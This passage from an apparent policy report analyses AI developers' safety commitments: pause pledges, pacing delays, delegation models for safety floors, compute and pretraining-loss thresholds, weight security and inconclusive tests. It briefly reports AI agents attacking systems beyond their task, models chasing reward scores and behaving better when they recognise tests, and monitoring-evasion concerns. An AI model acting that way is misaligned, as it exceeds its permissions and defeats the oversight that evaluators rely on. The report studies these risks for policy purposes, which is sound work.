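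A pause is also more useful at some times than at others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a pause forced by a rigid rule in 2023 would have been mostly wasted, and a pause is more attractive now.

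### Tightening and loosening

The power to loosen a commitment is more dangerous than the power to tighten it. An untrustworthy developer that can loosen its commitments can expose other people to harm, while the worst it can do with the power to tighten is leave it unused. A rule could therefore forbid loosening and leave developers free to add any restrictions they like. Zhu found that when developers change existing commitments, they mostly loosen them.

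A ban on loosening would still have drawbacks. In the example, the whole option value of 2 comes from being able to drop the strict rule when the risk turns out to be low. Safeguards also draw on the same staff. If a company may never relax its work on weight theft, it may not have enough people to strengthen its monitoring of what its own models do, even if monitoring has become more urgent. But this problem mostly affects commitments to do particular work. A commitment to pause leaves safety staff free to work on whatever matters most, although the company may lose the revenue that pays them.

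### When people dispute the probabilities

In the example, high and low risk are equally likely, but nobody has a reliable way to estimate such probabilities for advanced AI, and informed people disagree widely about them. This is deep uncertainty, in which people don't know, or can't agree on, the probabilities or even the right model of the problem.

The answer is quite sensitive to those numbers. Someone who puts the chance of high risk at 80% should prefer revision only if $q$ is below 0.1, while someone who puts it at 30% should prefer revision unless $q$ is above 0.93. So two people can agree on how far to trust a developer and still disagree about whether to bind it. They can also disagree about the costs. If the loose rule would cost 1,000 instead of 10 when the risk is high, revision wins only if $q$ is below 0.004, even at equal odds of high and low risk.

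One way to decide without probabilities is to compare the worst cases. The largest possible loss is 4 under the strict lock and 10 under revision by a developer that might ignore the evidence. The lock is better by this standard, so deep uncertainty doesn't automatically favour flexibility.

However, the example lists only two rules and two states of the world, and under deep uncertainty that list may be wrong. A company might lock in strict protection against thieves and then discover that the main danger comes from its own models acting without permission inside its network. Neither of the listed rules would help much, so someone would need the power to write a new one. This is probably the best reason to avoid a permanent lock. A legislature, a regulator or a group of trustees could hold that power instead of the developer, and might have less reason to choose the loose rule regardless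 of the state of the world.

### How Anthropic used its freedom in late 2026

Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026. Less than seven months later, in his September essay, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He proposed that developers admit outside evaluators, and that democratic countries coordinate on the pace of development and then seek an understanding with authoritarian governments. Anthropic unilaterally committed only to admitting the evaluators, who would have roughly the same access as an employee.

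*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in October Amodei defended the company's record and said it had held back its Mythos model for four months. He announced more restraint on 30 November, in the second part of the essay.

Anthropic's newest measure is a 14-day wait after training each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", during which it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the full passage, in which Amodei says the company is adopting the wait "as an experiment". Anthropic can still use the new model for safety and security work during the two weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. Amodei would like the law to require a much longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and to let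 an agency increase it substantially. Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

The company also postponed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if the company isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that no particular incident prompted the decision. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, writes that the main aims are to protect the weights and improve the model's alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

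The pause in releasing new frontier models is a separate measure, although Johnson treated the two as one. It has no fixed length. Anthropic will resume general release once it has improved its misuse classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests. It had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company is also moving more than 100 people from the teams that build its models to safety and security, after moving dozens in recent months.

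Critics mostly objected that the steps were too small. Häggström supposes that, once AI begins to improve itself, Anthropic will lose the ability to stop it after six more generations of Claude. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. He considers even this optimistic because it assumes no progress during the waits. He also thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop regardless of what its competitors do.

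Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, which models the course of AI development, gives a more detailed estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The model predicts that if Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians with a wide spread, and the estimates for the 60 to 90 day wait assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and thinks it is good practice for longer waits, but would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate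 an international slowdown.

In the same model, the six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, so the training run can use better methods when it starts. This doesn't contradict Amodei, who was comparing the delay with Anthropic's lead over its rivals. A six-week delay could be commercially expensive and still do little to slow the arrival of dangerous AI.

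The measures are also easy to reverse. Amodei describes them as first steps that he hopes to formalise over time, and until that happens Anthropic can end its experiment without breaking a promise. Anthropic has decent reasons not to fix the length of the wait yet. Ortutay reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier on well-specified tasks, so 14 days now covers far more progress than it would have then. But rivals and legislators can't plan around a wait that may be gone by spring. Investors didn't seem to mind the measures, since Anthropic's shares closed almost 16% higher on the day of the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, but if restraint cost the company little or even made it money this time, that is weak evidence of what it would do when restraint is expensive.

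The old pledge set only a minimum, so Anthropic could have added a waiting period or started a training run late without the freedom it gained in February. The new policy let it carry on after meeting the automated-research threshold without the security against state theft that version 2.2 would have required at a comparable point. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that security within about two years except by pausing development, potentially for years, or by prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. If the risk is low, dropping the pledge saved Anthropic from a very expensive mistake. If the risk is high, the company has dropped the strict rule in the very situation it was written for, and a six-week delay makes up for little of the lost protection.

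## How much discretion to leave: a simple model

So far this report has compared locking a rule with leaving the developer free to rewrite it, but many rules lie in between. For example, Anthropic's current policy commits it to safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 and lets it decide how much further to go. A simple model from the economics of delegation shows when a minimum like this is better than both extremes, and how high it should be.

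### Comparing a fixed level, full discretion and a floor

Suppose a developer has to choose a level of caution $x$ for its next model, measured, for example, in months of testing or spending on security. The right level is $t$. A regulator has to write the rule before anyone knows $t$, and thinks every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The developer then learns $t$, but nobody else does. Society's loss is $(x-t)^2$, so a large error is much worse than a small one, and too much caution is as bad as an equal shortfall. The developer would like to choose $t-b$, where $b$ is its bias toward too little caution.

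If the regulator fixes the level at $c$, the average loss is

$$\int_0^1 (c-t)^2\,dt = \frac{1}{12} + \left(c-\frac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

The best fixed level is therefore 0.5. Because it ignores everything the developer learns, it has a loss of 1/12, or about 0.083.

With full discretion, the developer always chooses a level that is too low by $b$, so the loss is $b^2$. The model allows levels below 0 to keep the algebra simple. Discretion beats the fixed level when $b$ is below about 0.289, the standard deviation of $t$. The regulator should therefore prefer the fixed level when the developer's bias is large relative to what the developer will learn. If the developer's tests reveal only a quarter of the variance in $t$, the cutoff falls to 0.144.

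Now suppose the regulator sets a floor $f$ and leaves the developer free above it. The developer chooses $t-b$ if that is above the floor, and $f$ otherwise, so the floor binds whenever $t$ is below $f+b$. The average loss is

$$L(f) = \int_0^{f+b}(f-t)^2\,dt + (1-f-b)\,b^2 = \frac{f^3+b^3}{3} + (1-f-b)\,b^2$$

The derivative of the loss with respect to $f$ is $f^2-b^2$, so the best floor is $f=b$, which gives a loss of $b^2-\frac{4}{3}b^3$. Raising the floor slightly helps when $t$ is between $f$ and $f+b$, because the developer is too lax there, and hurts when $t$ is below $f$. At $f=b$ these effects cancel. This solution holds for $b$ up to 0.5, where the floor reaches 0.5 and binds in every case. For any larger bias, the best floor is the fixed rule.

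| Bias $b$ | Loss with fixed level of 0.5 | Loss with full discretion | Loss with best floor | How often the floor binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 100% |

The floor helps most at a bias of 0.289, where the fixed level and full discretion are equally good. There it reduces the loss by almost 40%. It is only slightly better than full discretion when the bias is very small, and only slightly better than the fixed level when the bias is large.

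Among rules without lotteries or payments, a more elaborate one would not do better. Jain and Roy (2026) prove this in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* for the mirror image of the model, in which a regional manager wants to build more capacity than headquarters does. There, the best rule is a single cap, and the same formula gives its loss. They trace this classic result to Holmström's work in the 1970s.

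### When both sides would like to drop the floor

With a bias of 0.2 and a floor of 0.2, $t$ is below the floor one time in five. In those cases the developer has to be more cautious than even the regulator would like, and both would gain from lowering the floor. So the best rule includes some lock-in. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) points out the same feature in the standard model with a cap.

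The regulator can't agree to renegotiate only in those cases, because it can't identify them. When $t$ is between 0.2 and 0.4, the developer would also like a lower floor, but in that range the floor protects the public. If the regulator lowered the floor whenever the developer called it too strict, the result would be full discretion again, with a loss of 0.040.

Alternatively, the regulator could keep the decision and ask the developer for advice, but the developer would then have a reason to understate $t$. By Jain and Roy's formulas, a developer with a bias of 0.2 can credibly report at most whether $t$ is in the top tenth of its range. The loss is then 0.061, which is higher than if the developer decided. Once the bias reaches 0.25, the advice is worthless. So as long as the bias is small enough for advice to be useful, a regulator that can't commit to a rule in advance does better to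 let the developer decide than to ask for advice.

Discretion over a single decision has no value once the bias reaches 0.5, but *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* shows that linking two decisions can restore some of its value. Suppose a developer chooses levels of weight security and monitoring, where its bias is the same for both and the right levels are independent of each other. The regulator requires the two levels to add up to 1 and lets the developer divide them. The developer would like less of both, but because the total is fixed, it divides it according to need. The combined loss is half what it would be with both levels fixed at 0.5, however large the bias. A rule like this would let a company move staff from weight security to monitoring without letting it cut safety work overall.

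### Minimum savings and inflation caps

Economists have proved similar results in richer models. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, study a person who wants to save but expects to be tempted to spend. In advance, they value spending $c$ and saving $k$ at $\theta U(c)+W(k)$, where $\theta$ measures how much they will need to spend. When the time comes, they count only a fraction $\beta$ of $W(k)$. Only they will know $\theta$, so they decide in advance which combinations of spending and saving to allow themselves.

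Amador and colleagues prove that the best rule always includes a minimum level of saving if the need to spend has an upper limit. Some levels of spending are so high that no possible need would justify them, so ruling them out does no harm. Levels of caution below 0 in the model above can be ruled out for the same reason. The best minimum also rules out some choices that would occasionally be right, and it rises as the temptation gets stronger.

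A minimum alone is the best rule only if a further condition holds, which is roughly that the probability of greater needs doesn't fall too steeply. If that condition fails, a better rule also removes some of the options in the middle.

The paper applies its results to government spending limits, compulsory schooling, and goods whose benefits spill over to other people. The last case is the closest to AI, because a developer that adds caution bears the burden while much of the benefit goes to everyone else. However, the paper notes that taxes are the more standard remedy for such spillovers, and its model excludes payments.

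*The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe, 2005) models a central bank that knows more about the economy than the public does. As in Kydland and Prescott's account, the bank shares society's goals but is tempted to create surprise inflation once people have set their wages. The best rule is a cap on inflation, and it leaves the bank less discretion as the temptation grows relative to the importance of what the bank knows.

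The working-paper version, Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2003), gives the conditions and a worked example. In the example, the natural rate of unemployment $U$ measures the temptation, and the bank's private information averages zero. If the lowest value of that information is −1, the bank should have complete discretion at $U=0$, less as $U$ rises, and none once $U$ reaches 1.

The proof assumes that the bank's information is new in each period and that its distribution satisfies a standard regularity condition. Under these assumptions, society gains nothing by making the cap depend on the bank's past behaviour. This may change if the public later gets evidence of what the bank knew when it acted. For AI, audits and incident reports can provide such evidence, so a safety floor that rises after a bad record might work better than a constant one. Athey and colleagues also conclude that the cap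 should vary with anything the public can observe. A safety floor could similarly rise with published test results, which wouldn't require trusting the developer's judgement.

### How well the model fits AI

The regulator may set the floor in the wrong place, but small errors do little harm. With a bias of 0.2, a floor of 0.1 loses about 0.031 and a floor of 0.3 loses about 0.032, compared with 0.029 for the best floor. A floor of 0.4, however, is no better than having none, and a floor of 0.6 is about as bad as the fixed rule.

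A requirement may also be impossible to meet on time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) considers a regulator that promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below about 1% and to delay AI development by no more than twelve months. In an illustrative scenario, the regulator can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, and nobody has measured how productive it is.

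Whether a floor is the best rule also depends on the distribution of $t$. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives a counterexample for caps that is easy to adapt to floors. Suppose the right level is either 0.1 or 0.6, with equal probability, and the bias is 0.1. The best floor is 0.1, which loses 0.005 on average because the developer chooses 0.5 when the right level is 0.6. If the regulator allows only 0.1 and 0.6, the developer picks the right level every time. Stepped safety levels such as ASL-3 work somewhat like this.

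Jia proves that a regulator who knows only the average of the developer's private information can best protect against the worst case by drawing the limit by lottery and announcing it before the developer chooses. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) also derives a rule with random limits, combined with a default action. A legislature seems unlikely to choose a safety floor by lottery, and Jia acknowledges that such lotteries are uncommon.

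Squared loss is a poor description of catastrophe because it treats too much and too little caution alike. If too little caution instead causes $k$ times the loss of too much, the best floor becomes $b\sqrt{k}$. With a bias of 0.2 and $k=4$, it is 0.4, the same floor that was useless when the losses were equal. At $k=16$, the best rule leaves no discretion and fixes the level at 0.8. Many people who worry about extinction would put $k$ far higher, and for them the best rule in the model is a strict lock unless the bias is tiny. This assumes the developer's bias stays the same, although a catastrophe would hurt the developer too.

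People also disagree about $b$. Those who trust a company's leadership may think its bias is close to zero, while critics may think it is large enough to justify a lock. Suppose the regulator thinks $b$ is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4. The best floor is then the square root of the average of $b^2$, about 0.29. This is higher than the average bias of 0.25 because a low floor does most of its damage when the bias is large. So disagreement about the bias is a reason to set a somewhat higher floor, not to abandon the floor. Amador and colleagues similarly find that a minimum remains part of the best rule when the strength of the temptation is uncertain.

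The bias may also depend on what rivals do. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, the labs would accept another month of delay if it lowered the cumulative hazard of catastrophe (which is close to its probability when small) by at least 0.25 percentage points. A racing lab would require a reduction of 8.3 points. About 0.5 points of the difference arise because each lab counts only its own third of the hazard, and 7.5 come from competition for the prize. These figures describe a hypothetical scenario. Gan assumed a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, and set the strength of competition so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research.

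If most of the bias comes from competition, a floor that binds every lab could reduce the bias itself, but a floor that binds only one lab leaves the others racing. In Gan's model, when one lab holds back, its rivals may slow down or speed up, depending on the size of the prize. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds that two firms facing an intermediate level of danger can settle into either racing or mutual restraint. A credible floor might then help mainly by changing what each firm expects the other to do.

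A floor on one company could even increase that company's bias by making it fall behind its competitors. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were losing the race in a laboratory game were more inclined to choose the unsafe option.

The effect of the floor also depends on which companies in the supply chain it covers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose system and others that adapt it for particular fields. A weak minimum standard for the adapting companies alone made the final product less safe in two of the three fields, presumably because the general-purpose developer could leave more of the safety work to them. Applying standards to both avoided the problem.

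## Thresholds that turn out to be set wrong

A floor slightly too high or too low does little harm, but real thresholds can miss by a factor of ten or more. A miscalibrated threshold triggers duties too early, too late or by the wrong measure, and a threshold can also fail in ways that have little to do with calibration. Developers and legislators have run into four kinds of error:

- The line is at the wrong level.
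- The line uses the wrong measure, so models can become more dangerous without getting any closer to it.
- Nobody can build the safeguard that the threshold requires.
- Tests cannot settle whether a model has crossed the line.

Whoever can revise the rule can at least try to correct these errors. If nobody can, they last as long as the rule does.

### A fixed line while training gets cheaper

Legislators have mostly set thresholds in training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at $10^{26}$.

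A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the compute needed falls about sixfold a year. An older estimate, used in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), is about threefold. The table shows how many operations it would take in later years to produce an ability that needs $10^{26}$ today.

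| Years from now | Sixfold improvement a year | Threefold improvement a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10^{26}$ | $10^{26}$ |
| 1 | $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ | $3.3 \times 10^{25}$ |
| 2 | $2.8 \times 10^{24}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ |

At the faster rate, a model that only just crosses California's line today could be produced about 15 months from now without crossing even the EU's lower line. At the slower rate, this would take a little over two years.

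The threshold of $10^{26}$ operations already misses important models. In December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than $10^{26}$ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The post is mainly about a different measure, but this disclosure matters more for existing law. According to a Chinese account of the post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding $10^{26}$ operations in a single training run, even if it put no limit on the speed of its research. Anthropic has been asking since June for the threshold to be lowered to $10^{25}$.

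A lower threshold can instead cover too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, counted about 30 publicly available models above $10^{25}$ FLOP in April 2025. By the end of 2028, they forecast between 103 and 306 models above that threshold, with a median of 165, and between 45 and 148 above $10^{26}$. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects a median of over 200 notable models above $10^{26}$ by the start of 2030, though its scenarios range from 61 to 528. A regulator that planned for a few dozen models could be short of staff, or spend its time on models that nobody is worried about.

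These forecasts may be too high. Both extrapolate from outsiders' estimates of training compute, and Kaplan says the public estimates for Claude have typically been too high. Both also assume that developers will keep making their training runs much larger.

It is also unclear how many of the extra models would be harmless. At the sixfold rate, a model trained with $10^{25}$ operations in 2028 would be as capable as one trained with about $2 \times 10^{27}$ in 2025, far above either threshold. It would be unremarkable in 2028, but it could help someone build a weapon just as well as if it were the best model in the world. Whether it should still count as dangerous would depend on how much defences had improved by then.

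Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, think it isn't obvious whether a compute threshold should be raised or lowered. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. But there would be reason to raise it if regulators learn that models just above it pose little risk, or if society gets better at withstanding attacks. As training runs of that size get cheaper, smaller companies will be able to afford them, and the burden on those companies is another reason to raise it.

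One alternative is a threshold that moves with the frontier. Kumar and Manning found that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would apply to a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year. That would be much easier to administer. However, it would also exempt a model whenever another company trained a much larger one, even if the first model was as dangerous as before.

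### When compute stops tracking ability

In a 2025 essay written with a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, Epoch AI argued that regulators could deal with cheaper pretraining by updating the compute threshold from time to time, but that the training process itself was also changing. When EU officials drafted the AI Act, pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, took 90–99% of training compute. Since then, developers have relied much more on the steps that follow pretraining.

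The essay's main example is OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. It was probably built on GPT-4o, with extra training that likely used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. At its high setting, o1 scored 77% on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, and 95% on hard mathematics problems, compared with 50%. Spending the same compute on more pretraining would hardly have changed the scores, but a threshold based on total compute would count both uses equally.

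Developers can also move compute to places where regulators don't count it. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger one, and most rules count only the small model's training. An early distilled model, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance while using about 3% of the compute. A developer can also spend compute on generating training data or on building the models that grade answers during training. Connecting a model to a web browser or coding tools also lets it do more, without any further training.

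In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute, partly because later training usually added around 1% to the total and at most about 14% in the large cases they knew of. That was a sensible simplification at the time. A year later, Epoch AI reported that the compute used for reasoning training had been growing roughly tenfold every three to five months and could soon account for most of the total. If a legislature had made the 2024 definition permanent, the law would soon have excluded much of the training that makes models more capable.

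### The dispute over a limit on pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed pretraining loss as a replacement for compute. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, after pretraining but before any later training, so a lower loss means a better model. Perplexity is the same quantity on a different scale. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's losses since GPT-3.5 and argued that developers should use the measure to inform shared safety standards.

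As Kaplan summarises the proposal, each company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring its models' behaviour. This is another if-then commitment, but it uses loss instead of a capability test.

Loss has advantages over compute. It falls when a company finds a better algorithm, so it doesn't have the drift problem in the same form. Developers can measure it before the later stages of training, which may bring their own risks, and it doesn't max out as ordinary benchmarks do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who calls loss a natural measure to track and set limits on. Mowshowitz also welcomes it, but notes that it covers only pretraining and that scores depend on a company's data and on how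 its models split text into pieces.

Kaplan's reply on 4 December praised OpenAI for releasing the data and added Anthropic's own. He thinks loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The most serious problem is that loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. 机器之心 gives the figures for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

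| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was more capable. Three Claude Sonnet models all had a loss of 0.279, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little in loss. So a limit just beyond GPT-4's loss would have allowed most of the progress OpenAI made in that time.

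Kaplan's next objection is that developers could deliberately make their loss look worse without weakening the finished model, by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining or by adding other training goals. This would cost them almost nothing, because customers pay for what the finished model can do, not for its loss. It is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. To lower its score on a capability index, by contrast, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie, and an auditor has a better chance of catching a lie.

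Finally, Kaplan argues that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and a badly designed reward in any of them can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing what its developers want. He also reports that in an automated audit of four recent Claude models, misbehaviour scores (lower is better) fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

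Kaplan's first objection is very hard to answer if loss is the only measure, though Pachocki had also proposed limits based on other measurements. The evidence for his last objection is weaker. It comes from four models made and audited by one company, and their scores are close together. Kaplan acknowledges that the largest model was also the best at recognising tests, so it may simply have behaved better because it was being observed. OpenAI has the opposite worry, that models with stronger pretraining can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts that this is happening to some extent, but predicts that stronger pretraining will also improve the models that do the monitoring.

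A limit on pretraining loss could also end up at the wrong level. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the old rate, the company would have taken more than two years to reach a limit set 0.05 below its current loss. At the new rate, it would take about four months. According to 机器之心, METR found no matching acceleration in OpenAI's capability scores, so a limit based on the old relationship between loss and capability could stop a company earlier than intended. Some of the change might not be real. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, although Mowshowitz himself doubts it.

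The two companies' losses are not comparable either. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. A common limit would need a shared test set that every company kept out of its training data.

Kaplan proposes replacing the single limit with a combination of measures. Loss would remain as an early warning, alongside the capabilities of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the results, including for models the public cannot use. This would be harder to game than loss alone, but it would give the companies more to argue about. If capabilities jump while monitoring improves, for example, someone would have to decide whether the company may continue.

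The capability measure has weaknesses of its own. Kaplan suggests the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is based on the method of Ho and colleagues. They assume that model $m$ gets the following score on benchmark $b$:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, $\alpha_b$ sets how quickly scores rise with capability, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Ho and colleagues estimated these values together from 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so they could compare models that had never been tested on the same benchmark.

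The method works well for tracking general progress, but a single score can fail to show an unusual strength. Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that used images. A model with an ordinary overall score could likewise be exceptionally good at virology. A limit on the index might miss that model, so a developer would still need separate tests for the most dangerous skills.

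### Security that nobody can yet provide

Even a well-placed threshold is of little use if developers can't meet the duty it triggers. The clearest example is the duty to protect model weights from theft. A thief who has the weights needs little more than the model's basic design and some computing power to use the model without restrictions. RAND (2024) defined five levels of security, drawing on interviews with 32 experts, including government security officials and staff of AI companies. The top level, SL5, should withstand high-priority operations by the most capable state attackers.

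RAND called this level "currently not possible", as Anthropic pointed out when it dropped its pause pledge, and thought that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. SecurityWeek quotes a slightly narrower statement, that companies cannot yet protect models that interact with the internet from such attackers. Nearly all commercial models interact with the internet, so a developer would probably have to give up much of its business to get close to this level.

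An if-then commitment becomes a ban when it requires an impossible safeguard. Not building a model may be the right decision if it would be catastrophic in the hands of a hostile state and nobody can stop that state from stealing it. But a ban is a much bigger commitment than "add these safeguards first", and people who agreed to add safeguards may not have meant to accept a ban.

Anthropic had this problem with the higher levels of its policy. It had specified ASL-3 in detail, and says it put those safeguards in place at reasonable cost. It left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it expected to know more by the time they mattered. As those levels came closer, the company could have defined their safeguards so that compliance was easy. It revised the policy instead, and says that choosing easy definitions would have undermined the policy's purpose.

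A company that could not revise its policy would have had a strong reason to choose the easy definition. Making a commitment's wording permanent doesn't help much if its author can still decide what the words mean.

A commitment that a company can't meet now can also become achievable later. RAND urged companies to begin investing at once because good security takes years to build. A commitment that looks unachievable when a company makes it may prompt it to start the work, so a developer's claim that it can't comply is more convincing if it has spent heavily on trying.

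### Models in the zone of ambiguity

Anthropic's tests for biological weapons raised a different problem. The threshold seemed sensibly set, and the company could put the safeguards in place, but it couldn't tell whether its models had crossed the threshold. It called this the "zone of ambiguity".

The quick tests measure knowledge that anyone would need to make a weapon. A model that fails probably can't help much, so failing is good evidence of safety. Passing is much weaker evidence of danger, because making a weapon also takes practical skills that a written test doesn't measure. Suppose half of models are dangerous, and that all of those pass, along with 80% of the harmless ones. A pass then raises the probability that a model is dangerous only from 50% to about 56%. Once all new models pass, the test can't be used to tell the dangerous ones from the harmless ones.

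Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, has called for tests that can confirm serious risks as well as rule them out, and that stay difficult as models improve. Anthropic's laboratory trial tested for the actual risk more directly, but it was slow and still inconclusive. A developer could run faster tests that give less certain results, or wait for a better answer and get it only after replacing the model.

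When tests are inconclusive, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy put it on the company, so safeguards became mandatory once tests could no longer show that the model was safe, which could be well before it was dangerous. If critics had to prove danger instead, the same threshold would take effect much later, perhaps only after an attack. A permanent rule would therefore have to fix the burden of proof as well as the threshold. Even then, its strictness would change as the tests changed. Inconclusive results also make it easier to pressure the people who interpret them.

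Anthropic's precautionary use of the ASL-3 safeguards, which began in May 2025, worked reasonably well because the burden was manageable. It would be much harder to pause for years on the basis of a test that both dangerous and harmless models pass.

### The Delaney Clause

The Delaney Clause is a long-standing safety rule in American food law whose strictness depended on the state of testing. Congress added it in 1958, after Representative James Delaney of New York pushed for it. The clause barred regulators from treating a food additive as safe if it caused cancer in people or animals, and it made no exception for small doses.

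At first, the clause was more lenient in practice than on paper, because laboratories had tested relatively few chemicals for cancer and chemists often could not detect traces below about one part per million. By the 1980s, animal tests had identified far more carcinogens and chemists could find many substances at one part per billion or less, so the clause prohibited much more even though Congress had not changed it.

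In 1962, Congress passed a related rule that allowed farmers to give livestock carcinogenic drugs as long as approved tests found no residue in the meat. More sensitive tests later found traces of DES, a synthetic hormone that made cattle grow faster, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) banned it for livestock in 1979. The permitted amount had fallen because the tests had improved, not because anyone had decided that a smaller amount was dangerous.

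Regulators eventually tried to make an exception for tiny risks. The FDA approved two dyes for cosmetics after estimating that one would cause cancer in at most one in 19 billion users and the other in at most one in 9 million. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals court accepted that these risks were trivial, but ruled that the version of the clause for colour additives allowed no exceptions. In 1992, another appeals court reached the same conclusion about pesticide residues in processed food.

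The strict rule did not always make food safer. In 1987, a National Academy of Sciences committee described what it called the Delaney paradox. The Delaney Clause could keep a new pesticide off the market because of a very small cancer risk, while farmers kept using older, more dangerous ones that regulators had approved under looser standards.

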